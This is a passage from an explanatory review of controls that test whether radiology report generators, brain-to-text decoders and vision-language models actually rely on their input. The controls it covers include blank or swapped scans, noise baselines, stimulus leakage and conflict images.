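| Show, Attend and Tell (generator) | 33.3 | 10.4 | 87.7% |
| CDGPT2 (generator) | 36.0 | 9.6 | 86.0% |
| Fixed report chosen for BLEU-4 | 42.2 | 12.4 | 89.1% |
| Fixed report chosen for label accuracy | 31.5 | 6.8 | 91.3% |
| Frequent words joined together | 49.1 | 10.5 | 78.7% |

Only Show, Attend and Tell beat the fixed reports on CIDEr, which gives little weight to phrases that occur in every report. That model scored 0.40, while the best fixed report scored 0.29 and CDGPT2 scored 0.25.

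A fixed report could in principle outscore even a generator that uses the scan well. The researchers therefore also shuffled each generator's reports among the patients, which keeps the style and the mix of diagnoses and breaks only the link to the scan. In this experiment, which included the summary section of the reports, the shuffled reports scored nearly as well as the originals. Label accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.2% for Show, Attend and Tell and from 86.3% to 85.4% for CDGPT2, and rose from 87.4% to 87.5% for a third generator. Of all the scores they tested, only one showed a significant drop, and only for CDGPT2.

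Those generators were small and trained on only about 2,500 cases. Current ones clearly get more from the scan. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*, tested seven generators, one of them in two modes, on a much larger collection. F1 over five diseases ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, whereas giving every patient the same normal report would score 0. Their own system, RadCarve, scored highest. It selects regions of the X-ray, then writes a separate passage about each set of regions.

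They also checked whether RadCarve's text depends on the regions it selects. In 86,011 pairs of text and regions, they replaced the correct regions with an equal number of others from the same X-ray. The radiologist's text became less probable in nearly every pair.

Even so, current generators do not reliably stop when there is nothing to describe. Given an all-black image, the other generators in the study still wrote clinical descriptions, and some reported disease. ChEX wrote 25 passages, more than its average of 20.6 for real X-rays. RadCarve wrote one passage instead of its usual 5.6, and CheXbert found none of its 14 labels in that passage. The test used only one image, so it provides little evidence of how often this failure happens.

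Later sentences in a report may depend on the scan less than earlier ones. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and Subramanian (2026), who gave a generator increasing amounts of the correct report and compared its performance on real and blank images. The difference in performance shrank as the generator was given more text. An evaluator who supplies the beginning of a report and scores only the end will therefore find that the generator relies little on the image, even if it would need the image to write the beginning itself.

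### Questions about missing and swapped scans

Many recent tests use questions instead of full reports, because a yes-or-no answer is easy to score. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine, and left the images out. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators often add. If a scan fails to upload, a model can therefore give an ordinary-looking diagnosis instead of an error message.

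The drop in accuracy without the image depends on the questions as well as the model. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered multiple-choice questions about medical images, each with a short case description. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its score fell from 80.89 to 67.56 without the images. Scores on a similar set from *JAMA* stayed relatively stable. A model could use images well and still show no drop on the *JAMA* questions, because the text is often enough to answer them.

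Swapping the scan is a more direct test than removing it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, they kept the wording and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one version of the test and reversed in the other. A perfect system would keep all its correct answers in the first version and change all of them in the second.

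| System | Correct answers kept, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78% | 54% |
| Image classifier without a language model | 82% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed about as many answers when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite label, so the image affected its answers, but the changes did not track the label. The next three systems did use the X-ray, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

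Much of that half may have causes other than the language prior, because the classifier in the last row has no language model and also failed to change 40% of its answers. The findings may be hard to see, or some of the labels, which the researchers took from existing datasets, may be wrong.

Two of the eight systems received the questions but not the X-rays. One of them, a text-only version of MedGemma, answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on these questions. On the questions that required the X-ray, balanced accuracy was 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B and 53.0% for the text-only model. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on present and absent findings, so always giving the same answer scores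 50%.

Radiologists had drawn boxes around the finding in the same 452 X-rays. For the three multimodal systems that used the image, blacking out the box changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers, while blacking out an equal area in a distant corner changed 3% to 10%. The marked region therefore had some influence, but most of the correct answers did not change when it was hidden. In some cases a second box stayed visible, but the figures were similar, 13% to 38%, where there was only one. The systems' confidence was not higher for the correct answers that depended on the marked region.

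Lotfinia and colleagues also tried obviously wrong images, which were a poor substitute for swapping in another patient's scan. When shown a photograph of a cat, the three systems answered "no" whenever they answered at all, and Gemma usually replied that there was no chest in the picture. A system can reject a cat and still rely on its prior for a real X-ray. Noise images have the same drawback, because they also give the system a clue that something is wrong, which another patient's scan does not.

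### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Report generators describe findings as "unchanged" from earlier scans they never received because their training reports are full of such comparisons. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, listed 18 keywords for such comparisons, including "unchanged", "stable" and "previous". About 76% of the 226,759 reports they used from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, contained at least one keyword. The share of reports that make a comparison is somewhat lower, because "change" also occurs in phrases such as "emphysematous changes".

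These sentences are unsupported, and they can also hide the finding. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that "cardiac size is unchanged" does not tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning the training reports. In the first, a classifier picked out sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the second, a smaller model marked individual words for deletion. Deletion matched human-edited reports more closely (F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for rewriting) and was cheaper. It removed 68% of the keywords from the training reports but left some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

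They then retrained a system that assembles reports from existing sentences. Its best BERTScore rose from 0.229 to 0.235 on a test set that a radiologist and two medical students had cleaned by hand.

Thoroughly cleaning the training data can remove nearly all references to earlier examinations from generated reports. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, 43.0% of generated reports contained such a reference. The researchers deleted every training sentence that their keyword program flagged and retrained the model from scratch. The references fell by 99.8%, but F1 for disease labels also fell by 4.0%. Because the same program counted the references in the generated reports, it would have missed any wording that it had also failed to remove from the training data.

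Banerjee and colleagues worked with a generator that had already learned the habit. They had GPT-4 remove the comparisons from 19,806 reports and used the results in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the generator to write the cleaned reports. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used both versions, with the cleaned report as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. It trains the model to increase this quantity:

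[log p_new(preferred) − log p_old(preferred)] − [log p_new(rejected) − log p_old(rejected)]

Here p_old is the probability the generator gave the report before this training, and p_new is the probability it gives now. Fine-tuning only makes the cleaned text more likely, while DPO also makes the original comparisons less likely. Most lines are the same in the original and cleaned reports, so the researchers tried giving those lines full weight, half weight or none.

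| Further training | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with such a line | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| DPO, identical lines at full weight | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| DPO, identical lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| DPO, identical lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

The first two columns of figures come from a keyword count on 1,383 studies. For the last column, a radiologist or a trainee compared the models' reports on 33 studies with the originals, without knowing which model had written which report.

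Fine-tuning on cleaned reports did not reduce the invented comparisons, but GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of such references from those reports, so the model was still learning from many of them. DPO reduced the number of lines with invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The version with the largest reduction also had major errors in 28 of the 33 reports, up from 21 before. The sample is too small to determine how much DPO reduces accuracy, but the increase is a reason to prefer the full-weight version, which removed most of the comparisons with no increase in major errors.

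Evaluators can also use reference reports without comparisons to earlier scans, so that a model gains nothing by inventing one. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this. Another approach is to supply the missing evidence. The model BioViL-T, described in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, takes the earlier X-ray as an additional input when there is one, so the images can support a claim that a finding is "unchanged".

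None of this makes a generator rely more on the current scan. A model that has stopped writing "heart size is unchanged" may now write "heart size is normal" from its language prior, and a keyword search can't detect that the statement didn't come from the scan.

### Scores next to those of radiologists

Radiologists also disagree and make mistakes. Alzughaibi cites discrepancy rates of 3% to 5% in everyday practice. Banerjee and colleagues started from a generator that made clinically significant errors in 64% of its reports, but it was a research model from 2024, and the reviewers compared each report with another radiologist's text.

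Lotfinia and colleagues had two radiologists and eight open-weight systems answer yes-or-no questions on a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists got 86% and 82% right, and the systems got between 50% and 73%. Guessing would get 50%, so the best system was 23 points above chance and the radiologists were 32 to 36 points above. The best system was therefore getting considerable information from the X-ray. However, the study tested only open-weight systems, and they only had to confirm or deny a finding named in the question, whereas a report generator has to identify findings without that prompt.

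## Checking brain decoders against noise and mismatched recordings

Nobody can read a sentence directly from a brain recording, so researchers judge a brain decoder by replacing the recording with noise or a recording of something else and measuring how far the decoder's score falls.

Much of this work uses fMRI, which tracks blood flow and so lags several seconds behind brain activity. A scanner takes an image about every two seconds, during which a listener typically hears 3 to 10 words (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023, *BrainLLM*). Such a recording is too coarse to determine each word, so a decoder can't write sentences without a language prior.

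### Separate models for the prior and the evidence

The fMRI decoder that Tang and colleagues published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2023 computes the prior and the evidence with different models. Three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to an expert comment from the Science Media Centre. The researchers built a separate decoder for each person:

1. GPT-1, an early language model, turns the words of the stories into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context.
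2. A linear model learns to predict brain responses from these numbers, at the 10,000 points in the brain where such predictions work best. This is the encoding model.
3. For a new recording, a language model proposes likely next words for each candidate text.
4. The encoding model predicts the brain response that each extended text would cause.
5. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the recording and goes back to step 3 for the next word.

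*fMRI2GES* (2025) treats a similar decoder as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

Take a story that has reached the words "she opened the". In this invented example, the language model proposes three continuations:

| Next word | Prior | Fit to the recording | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| letter | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| window | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

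The decoder chooses "letter" because the recording outweighs the prior. If all three words fitted the recording equally well, it would choose "door", which the prior favors. If the participant had heard "piano", the decoder would have missed it however clear the recording was, because that word was not among the language model's candidates.

The decoder in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) works on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. It adds a brain score and a language-model score, which lets researchers measure how much the decoder depends on its prior. The researchers chose the language model's weight using 50 development sentences. As they combined more observations, the chosen weight fell and then levelled off.

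Researchers can also run the language model alone, much as evaluators in radiology withhold the X-ray. Ye and colleagues list results for a ten-minute story called "Where There's Smoke". Without brain data, the language model scored 19.1 on BLEU-1, which counts matching words. With the three participants' recordings, the decoder of Tang and colleagues scored 23.3, 24.3 and 24.7, so the language model alone reached about four fifths of the decoder's score. The recordings lowered the word error rate from 96.4% to between 92.4% and 94.1%, which means most of the exact words were still wrong. Both measures give little credit for paraphrases, and such a slow signal is unlikely to support anything more exact.

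The no-brain score applies only to the language model that produced it. When Suvakovic and colleagues rebuilt this decoder, they used a larger language model, GPT-2 medium, instead of GPT-1 to propose words. Average BLEU-1 on three stories rose from 18.5 to 19.5, although the brain data and the encoding model had not changed. The larger model may have proposed better candidates for the encoding model, or it may just write more story-like text. Scoring both language models without brain data would help separate these explanations.

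### Feeding the recording into a language model

In BrainLLM, the decoder built by Ye and colleagues, a small network converts four consecutive fMRI images into vectors the same size as the word vectors of the language model, Llama-2. Llama-2 then writes the continuation from these vectors and the preceding text, without a separate encoding model. Training on brain data adjusts only the small network's roughly 6 million parameters and leaves Llama-2's 7 billion fixed.

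As a control, the researchers shuffled the recordings so that BrainLLM received a real recording from a different passage. The win rate in the table is the share of cases in which BrainLLM gave the correct continuation a higher probability with the right recording than with the shuffled one. A decoder that ignored the recording would have a win rate of about 50%.

| Dataset | Participants | BLEU-1, right recording | BLEU-1, shuffled | Win rate |
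|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 5 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 64.9% |
| Huth | 8 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 78.9% |
| Narratives | 28 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 66.5% |

The decoder used the recordings on all three datasets, but the shuffled version still reached 88% to 95% of the BLEU-1 score of the version with the right recordings. Human judges who compared 3,000 pairs of outputs from the Huth dataset also saw a modest difference, preferring the version with the right recording in 48.4% of judgements and the shuffled version in 39.2%.

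In this test, BrainLLM received the correct text up to the start of each passage, which is a mild form of teacher forcing. The control received the same text, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores are higher than a user could expect. When the researchers removed the preceding text, the scores fell and the win rates rose to 89%, 88% and 67%. The recording also helped somewhat more with continuations to which the language model assigned low probability, where the prior is least useful, but this correlation was weak (0.08 to 0.15).

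BrainLLM can also write a whole story from its own earlier output. On "Where There's Smoke" it scored 25.0 to 25.4 on BLEU-1, slightly above the decoder of Tang and colleagues. Its language model alone scored only 14.2, so the brain data appear to add about 11 points instead of 4 to 6. But Tang and colleagues had trained their language model on Reddit stories, which resemble the test story, while BrainLLM used a general-purpose model. BrainLLM's small network may have learned the storytelling style during training, in which case some of those 11 points would remain even if it were given the wrong recordings. Text generated without brain data can't be used to check this, because it is also generated without the trained network.

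To discourage their direct decoder from ignoring the brain data, Suvakovic and colleagues hid half of the preceding words during training. The decoder still ranked the correct word no better with real fMRI than with zeros. It produced 73 different words in 214 time windows, but the variety was almost the same with zeros, so the preceding words alone were enough to vary the output.

A decoder that receives other information along with brain data needs a control that removes only the brain data. *MindAlign* (2026) describes a decoder of inner speech that receives an image along with the fMRI recording. The decoder did better for every participant with real fMRI than with random fMRI and the same image, so the image can't be the only source of the text. A real recording of another thought would have been a stronger control than random fMRI, because random input can also disrupt a decoder.

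### Choosing the replacement recording

Noise and zeros differ from a real recording in many ways besides lacking its content. A decoder may write worse text because it has never received such input, and its builders may then conclude that it had been reading the brain. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* therefore adds a second control, which keeps the vectors computed from real recordings but pairs them with the wrong words. This is like testing an X-ray system by swapping in another patient's X-ray. *Brain-to-text* used a similar control in 2015, time-shifting recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface to measure what the language model could do without neural information.

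When the mismatched recording comes from another story, a decoder can beat the control by detecting only the general topic. Using a recording from elsewhere in the same story is a stricter test of whether the decoder picks up content specific to a passage, because the decoder has to distinguish that passage from others in the story.

The mismatched recording should also come from the same person and session. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* measured how similar EEG recordings were when participants silently repeated sentences. EEG signals vary with attention, fatigue and electrode position.

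| Pair of recordings from one person | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Close in time | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| On different days | 18.3 | 17.7 |

Brain recordings of two different sentences made close together in time were more alike than recordings of the same sentence made on different days. A decoder could therefore do better with the right recording than with one from another day because it had learned to recognize the day. Shuffling recordings within a session removes that advantage.

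A single shuffle can also score unusually high or low by chance. If researchers shuffle the pairings 99 times and the correct pairing scores higher than all of them, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 100.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examines decoders that turn fMRI recordings into pictures. These decoders have the same weakness as text decoders, because an image generator can produce a realistic photograph whether or not the recording supports it.

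The researchers took the recordings for a set of test pictures and shuffled the values at each point in the brain separately, which destroyed any link to the pictures. They then copied a selection step from an earlier study, generating five images for each test picture and keeping the one most similar to it. Some of the selected images looked convincing. The researchers show examples but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

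The choice of test pictures made such matches easier. The pictures came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection in which the researchers found only about 40 groups, each describable by a word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test pictures came from the same groups. A decoder that picked one of 40 equally common groups at random would be right 2.5% of the time, but with five tries, it would be right at least once 12% of the time. A text decoder gains the same advantage if its builders generate several sentences and report the one closest to the correct answer.

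The team next removed one group of pictures at a time from training. For example, they tested a decoder trained without skiing pictures on recordings of people looking at skiing pictures. The decoders often assigned none of the recordings to the removed group and placed them in groups from training instead.

Many such decoders first use linear regression to turn the recording into a list of features, numbers that describe the picture or its caption. Shirakawa and colleagues show that the result is always a weighted sum of the features in the training data:

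predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training examples, and the recording determines only the weights m₁ to m_N. If every training picture shows a giraffe or a tennis match, the prediction for an airplane is a mixture of giraffe and tennis, which the generator still turns into a realistic picture. In simulations, adding recordings from the same groups did not solve the problem, but adding enough new groups did. The number of groups needed grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so training data do not have to include every possible picture.

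A popular score hides this failure. In pairwise identification, the evaluator checks whether the decoder's output is closer to the correct item than to one other item from the test set. If a decoder can recognize only the group, it has to guess when both items belong to the same group. With k equally large groups, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

where q is its accuracy when the items come from different groups. With two groups and q = 1, the result is 75%. With 40 groups it is 98.75%, even though the decoder cannot tell one giraffe picture from another.

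The researchers made the test harder by comparing each prediction with the correct picture and all 8,859 training pictures. Features from CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, led to the correct picture almost 0% of the time. Features from an older image-recognition network did moderately well with the same participant's recordings, so the brain data contained information about individual pictures.

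The researchers also bypassed the brain data and gave the generator the true features of each picture. The two text-guided decoders still produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance, which better brain scanning could not have fixed. The equivalent check for a text decoder is to supply the correct sentence's features and see whether the decoder reproduces the sentence.

These checks are relevant to the more recent method in *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025). Horikawa recorded people's brain activity while they watched videos and used linear models to convert it into features that a language model had computed from the videos' captions. The method then replaced words in a candidate description, step by step, until its features matched those decoded from the brain. The descriptions captured the content of videos that people watched and of videos they recalled.

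The search looks for text that matches features decoded from the brain, and an evaluator can check those features before any text exists. This makes an error in the final text easier to trace than in a decoder like BrainLLM. But linear models of this kind can produce only mixtures of the captions they learned from, unless they use different parts of the brain for different features. Testing on kinds of scenes that were absent from training would show how far the method extends beyond those captions.

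### EEG decoders that score the same on noise

Claims about EEG-to-text decoding have held up worst under these controls. Jo and colleagues trained decoders on either real EEG or random numbers and tested each decoder on both. The EEG came from ZuCo, a collection of recordings made while people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for decoders built on three language models.

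| Trained on | Tested on | BART | PEGASUS | T5 | BART, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 | 39.31 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 | 39.34 |
| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 | 39.67 |
| noise | noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 39.69 |

Testing an EEG-trained decoder on noise measures whether it needs EEG input after training. Training and testing a decoder on noise measures how much it can learn from the sentences alone. This also avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, because the decoder has only ever received noise. BART and PEGASUS did slightly better when they were trained and tested on noise.

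T5 is the one possible exception. It lost 1.2 points when the researchers replaced the EEG with noise at test time, and 1.1 points (from 16.76 to 15.70) on another mix of reading tasks. But a T5 decoder trained and tested on noise scored 16.26 on that mix, so EEG added at most half a point.

The failure is easier to see in the outputs than in the scores. For a lukewarm film review, the BART decoder trained on EEG generated text about someone who "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the one trained on noise generated text about a man's university degree. With teacher forcing, the two decoders' outputs were identical garbled versions of the review.

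Teacher forcing made small differences between decoders look like progress. In 2023, Duan, Zhou and colleagues reported in *DeWave* a BLEU-1 of 41.35, compared with 40.12 for an earlier system. They said they had kept teacher forcing to make the comparison fair. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* retested DeWave on both EEG and noise. With teacher forcing, DeWave scored 41.25 on EEG and 41.62 on noise; without it, the scores were 14.36 and 14.42. Comparing two decoders under the same conditions reveals little about EEG decoding if neither uses the EEG signal.

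*Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, found that many EEG-to-text models did at least as well on noise as on EEG.

### Repeated recordings of the same sentences

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, attributes the problem more to the data than to the decoders. In ZuCo, no one reads the same sentence in more than one session, so a model has little chance of separating the sentence's signal from the day's noise. The researchers collected a new dataset, COFETT. Over eight days, two people read sentences and then silently recalled them. They repeated 1,124 sentences four times each and another 252 sentences 16 times each.

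The team also trained each model to convert the EEG into the vector that a language model computes for the whole sentence, instead of into text. The score is the correlation between the predicted vector and the language model's vector, multiplied by 100. The table lists this score beside BLEU-1 for text generated without teacher forcing.

| Model | Correlation, EEG | Correlation, noise | BLEU-1, EEG | BLEU-1, noise |
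|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-based | 14.92 | 5.96 | 14.36 | 14.18 |
| DeWave | 15.21 | 5.92 | 14.58 | 14.42 |
| T5 | 16.88 | 6.31 | 15.70 | 15.50 |
| EEGPT | 17.13 | 6.51 | 16.23 | 16.04 |

The correlations are good evidence that EEG carries some information about the sentence, but the BLEU scores show that the models could not use that information to produce better text. The researchers conclude that decoding without teacher forcing is feasible, but so far this holds only for matching a recording to a sentence vector, not for writing the sentence.

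It is also unclear whether the models can handle new sentences. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, EEGPT's correlation fell to 6.96, close to its noise score of 6.51. They attribute this to the loss of repeated measurements, which help a model ignore changes between sessions. But the repetitions also meant that the same sentences could occur in training and testing, so a model might have learned to recognize 252 familiar sentences. Consistent with that explanation, adding sentences that were not in the test set brought no further improvement. Training on repeated recordings of some sentences and testing on repeated recordings of new ones would separate the two explanations.

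A much larger study suggests that recordings from outside the skull can support some generalization. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 723 people and five million words, and its system could decode words absent from its training data. MEG was easier to decode than EEG, reading was easier than listening, and results kept improving with more data. Decoding single words is a more modest goal than writing sentences, and it leaves less for a language prior to fill in.

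*Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 system, also has a more modest goal. It decodes a few keywords from ZuCo recordings and uses a language model to build a sentence around them. The researchers compare sentences built from random, decoded and correct keywords. Random keywords show how well the language model scores without brain data, and correct keywords show the best it could score with perfect decoding. The team reports that the EEG-derived content carried sentence-specific information beyond the language prior.

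### Test sentences that also appear in training

Brain recordings are expensive, so researchers often have many people listen to the same stories. The Narratives dataset, for example, contains recordings of 345 people but only 27 stories. If researchers train a decoder on recordings from most of the people and test it on the rest, every test recording is new, but the decoder has already trained on the text it is supposed to produce, a problem called stimulus leakage.

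Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, measured how much of the test text also appeared in the training data. When Narratives was split by person, all of it did. The same kind of split on ZuCo, where people read many separate sentences, gave an overlap of about 22%. The overlap had a large effect on scores, as the table shows with BLEU-1 for the UniCoRN decoder on Narratives.

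| How the researchers divided the data | Text leaked into training | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly, by individual fMRI images | 100% | 72.8 |
| By person | 100% | 55.5 |
| By story | 0% | 25.9 |
| By person and story | 0% | 22.8 |

The decoder in the first three rows used a brain encoder with no pretraining, and the researchers trained it longer than its designers had. With leaked text, it beat the pretrained version by a wide margin and kept improving with further training, which is what memorization would produce. With the data split by story, ten more rounds of training made no difference.

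A shuffled-recording control can miss memorization. A decoder that has memorized 27 stories may need the recording to tell which story is playing, so it will do worse with the wrong recording and pass the control. Choosing among memorized texts may be useful for a device with a fixed set of commands, but it isn't evidence that the decoder could decode a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

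The split by person and story also keeps each test participant out of the training data, which only some uses require. Tang and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each person, so the training data had to include recordings of that person, and only the test text had to be new.

Leakage can also happen before researchers collect any recordings. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that large pretrained models have probably learned from public collections that also supply test items. ZuCo's Wikipedia sentences and film reviews may also be in a language model's training text. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing their own stimuli and keeping them offline.

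### The order in which to run the controls

The controls work best when the checks on data and scoring come first, because errors there can make every later result look good.

1. Divide the data by text before training, then look up the most similar training text for each test text. If the two are nearly identical, divide the data again.
2. If the decoder uses text features, give it the correct ones and see whether it can write the sentence. If it can't, replace the text generator before recording more brain data.
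3. Turn off teacher forcing and let the decoder continue from its own words. Score every output, or one chosen at random, and never the one closest to the answer.
4. Score the language model without a recording, using the same prompt, and then a decoder trained and tested on noise. The higher score is the signal-free baseline. If real recordings do not beat it, the remaining steps are unnecessary.
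5. Exchange real recordings between passages, within one person and session, and repeat this many times. A decoder that beats noise but not these exchanges is responding to something other than the words, such as the session.
6. Train without certain topics and test on them, then check whether the output identifies the correct passage among others on the same topic. A decoder that fails here after passing step 5 may still recognize familiar topics, and its users should read its sentences as guesses about the topic with invented details.

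## Testing with signals that contradict the usual answer

The controls for brain decoders remove the recording or swap it for another. A conflict test keeps the correct signal but uses cases where the usual answer is wrong. Such cases are needed because the usual answer is ordinarily correct. Given a picture of a dog, one system may count the legs while another identifies the animal and gives the usual number for dogs. Both answer "four", so their accuracy doesn't show which one counted. If the dog in the picture has five legs, the system that counts should answer "five" and the other should still answer "four".

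### What the two accuracy figures show

Suppose an evaluator shows a describer 100 pictures of ordinary dogs, then the same pictures with a fifth leg added, and asks how many legs each dog has.

| Pictures | Answers "four" | Answers "five" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs with four legs | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 dogs with five legs | 85 | 15 | 15% |

The 90% accuracy on ordinary dogs shows that the describer understands the question and usually gives the normal count, but it could score that well without looking at the legs. The 15% accuracy on five-legged dogs shows that a visible fifth leg rarely changes the answer. Even those 15 correct answers are weak evidence of counting, because the describer also answered "five" for 10 of the ordinary dogs, so the extra leg added only 5 such answers in 100.

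A test set with a realistic mix of pictures would hide this failure. If one picture in 100 showed an atypical dog, a describer that counted correctly in 90% of typical pictures and 15% of atypical ones would have an overall accuracy of about 89% (0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 15%). It would rank above a describer that counted correctly in 85% of both kinds.

Real describers can also give answers that are neither usual nor correct. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of errors on atypical pictures that match the usual answer. Its multiple-choice questions have three wrong options, so random errors would match the usual answer about a third of the time. A much higher share suggests that the system is following its language prior.

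### Pairs of similar photographs

Early conflict tests came from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular collection of these questions in which "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of those beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because the question writers could see the pictures and tended to ask about things in them.

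Goyal and colleagues paired each question with two similar photographs that had different answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) describes an earlier version for yes/no questions, in which people edited clipart scenes until the answer flipped. Photographs were harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question about it.

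The table compares a model that received the picture with a similar one that received only the question.

| Training data | Test data | With picture | Question only | Gain from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 54.40 | 48.21 | 6.19 |
| Original | Balanced | 47.56 | 41.40 | 6.16 |
| Balanced, about the same size | Balanced | 49.23 | 41.47 | 7.76 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 51.62 | 43.01 | 8.61 |

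The models with and without the picture both lost almost seven points on the balanced test. Having the picture raised the score by about six points on both tests, so the original score had mainly overstated how well the model used it. Training on balanced pairs made the picture somewhat more useful.

The question-only model still scored over 40%, because it gives the same answer for both photographs, and that answer can be right for one of them. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) uses a stricter score on pairs of clipart scenes. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both scenes, so one that guesses from the question alone scores zero.

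Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, including "What color is the banana?", for which they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. Natural photographs that contradict the usual answer therefore tend to be hardest to find for the questions that a system can answer most reliably without using the image.

### Pictures that defy common knowledge

Image generators can supply the missing pictures. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, used them to build ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture matches the usual answer and two contradict it, such as a soccer ball shaped like a ring. The researchers sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get one suitable picture. A conflicting picture had to meet these conditions:

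1. P(usual answer | question) is high.
2. P(correct answer | question, picture) is high.
3. P(correct answer | question) and P(usual answer | question, picture) are both low.

The third condition keeps accuracy without the signal near zero. Without the pictures, GPT-4o answered 92% of the usual cases correctly and none of the conflicting ones. With the pictures, it answered 66% of the conflicting ones correctly, while people answered 98% correctly.

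Each ViLP question followed a statement that hinted at the usual answer. When the researchers removed these statements, GPT-4o's score on pictures that contradicted the usual answer fell to 56%, while the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 35% to 42%. The wording of a question can therefore help one model and mislead another.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used an image generator to draw well-known animals and add a leg to each, and people kept 91 clear examples. The team also changed logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, for example adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo.

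Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unedited subjects correctly. On the seven conflict tasks, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. For the animals, accuracy was 2%, and 94% of the errors gave the normal number of legs.

One task used newly invented grids in which a single cell broke the pattern. Accuracy was 22%, and more than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells. The models could not have learned these grids in training, so their expectation that the cell would fit the pattern came from the picture and not from the language prior.

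### How newer models do

GPT-5 scored 31% on Vo and colleagues' tasks. It got 85% on counting chess pieces but only 5% on the animal tasks.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. Each edited picture showed something with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears.

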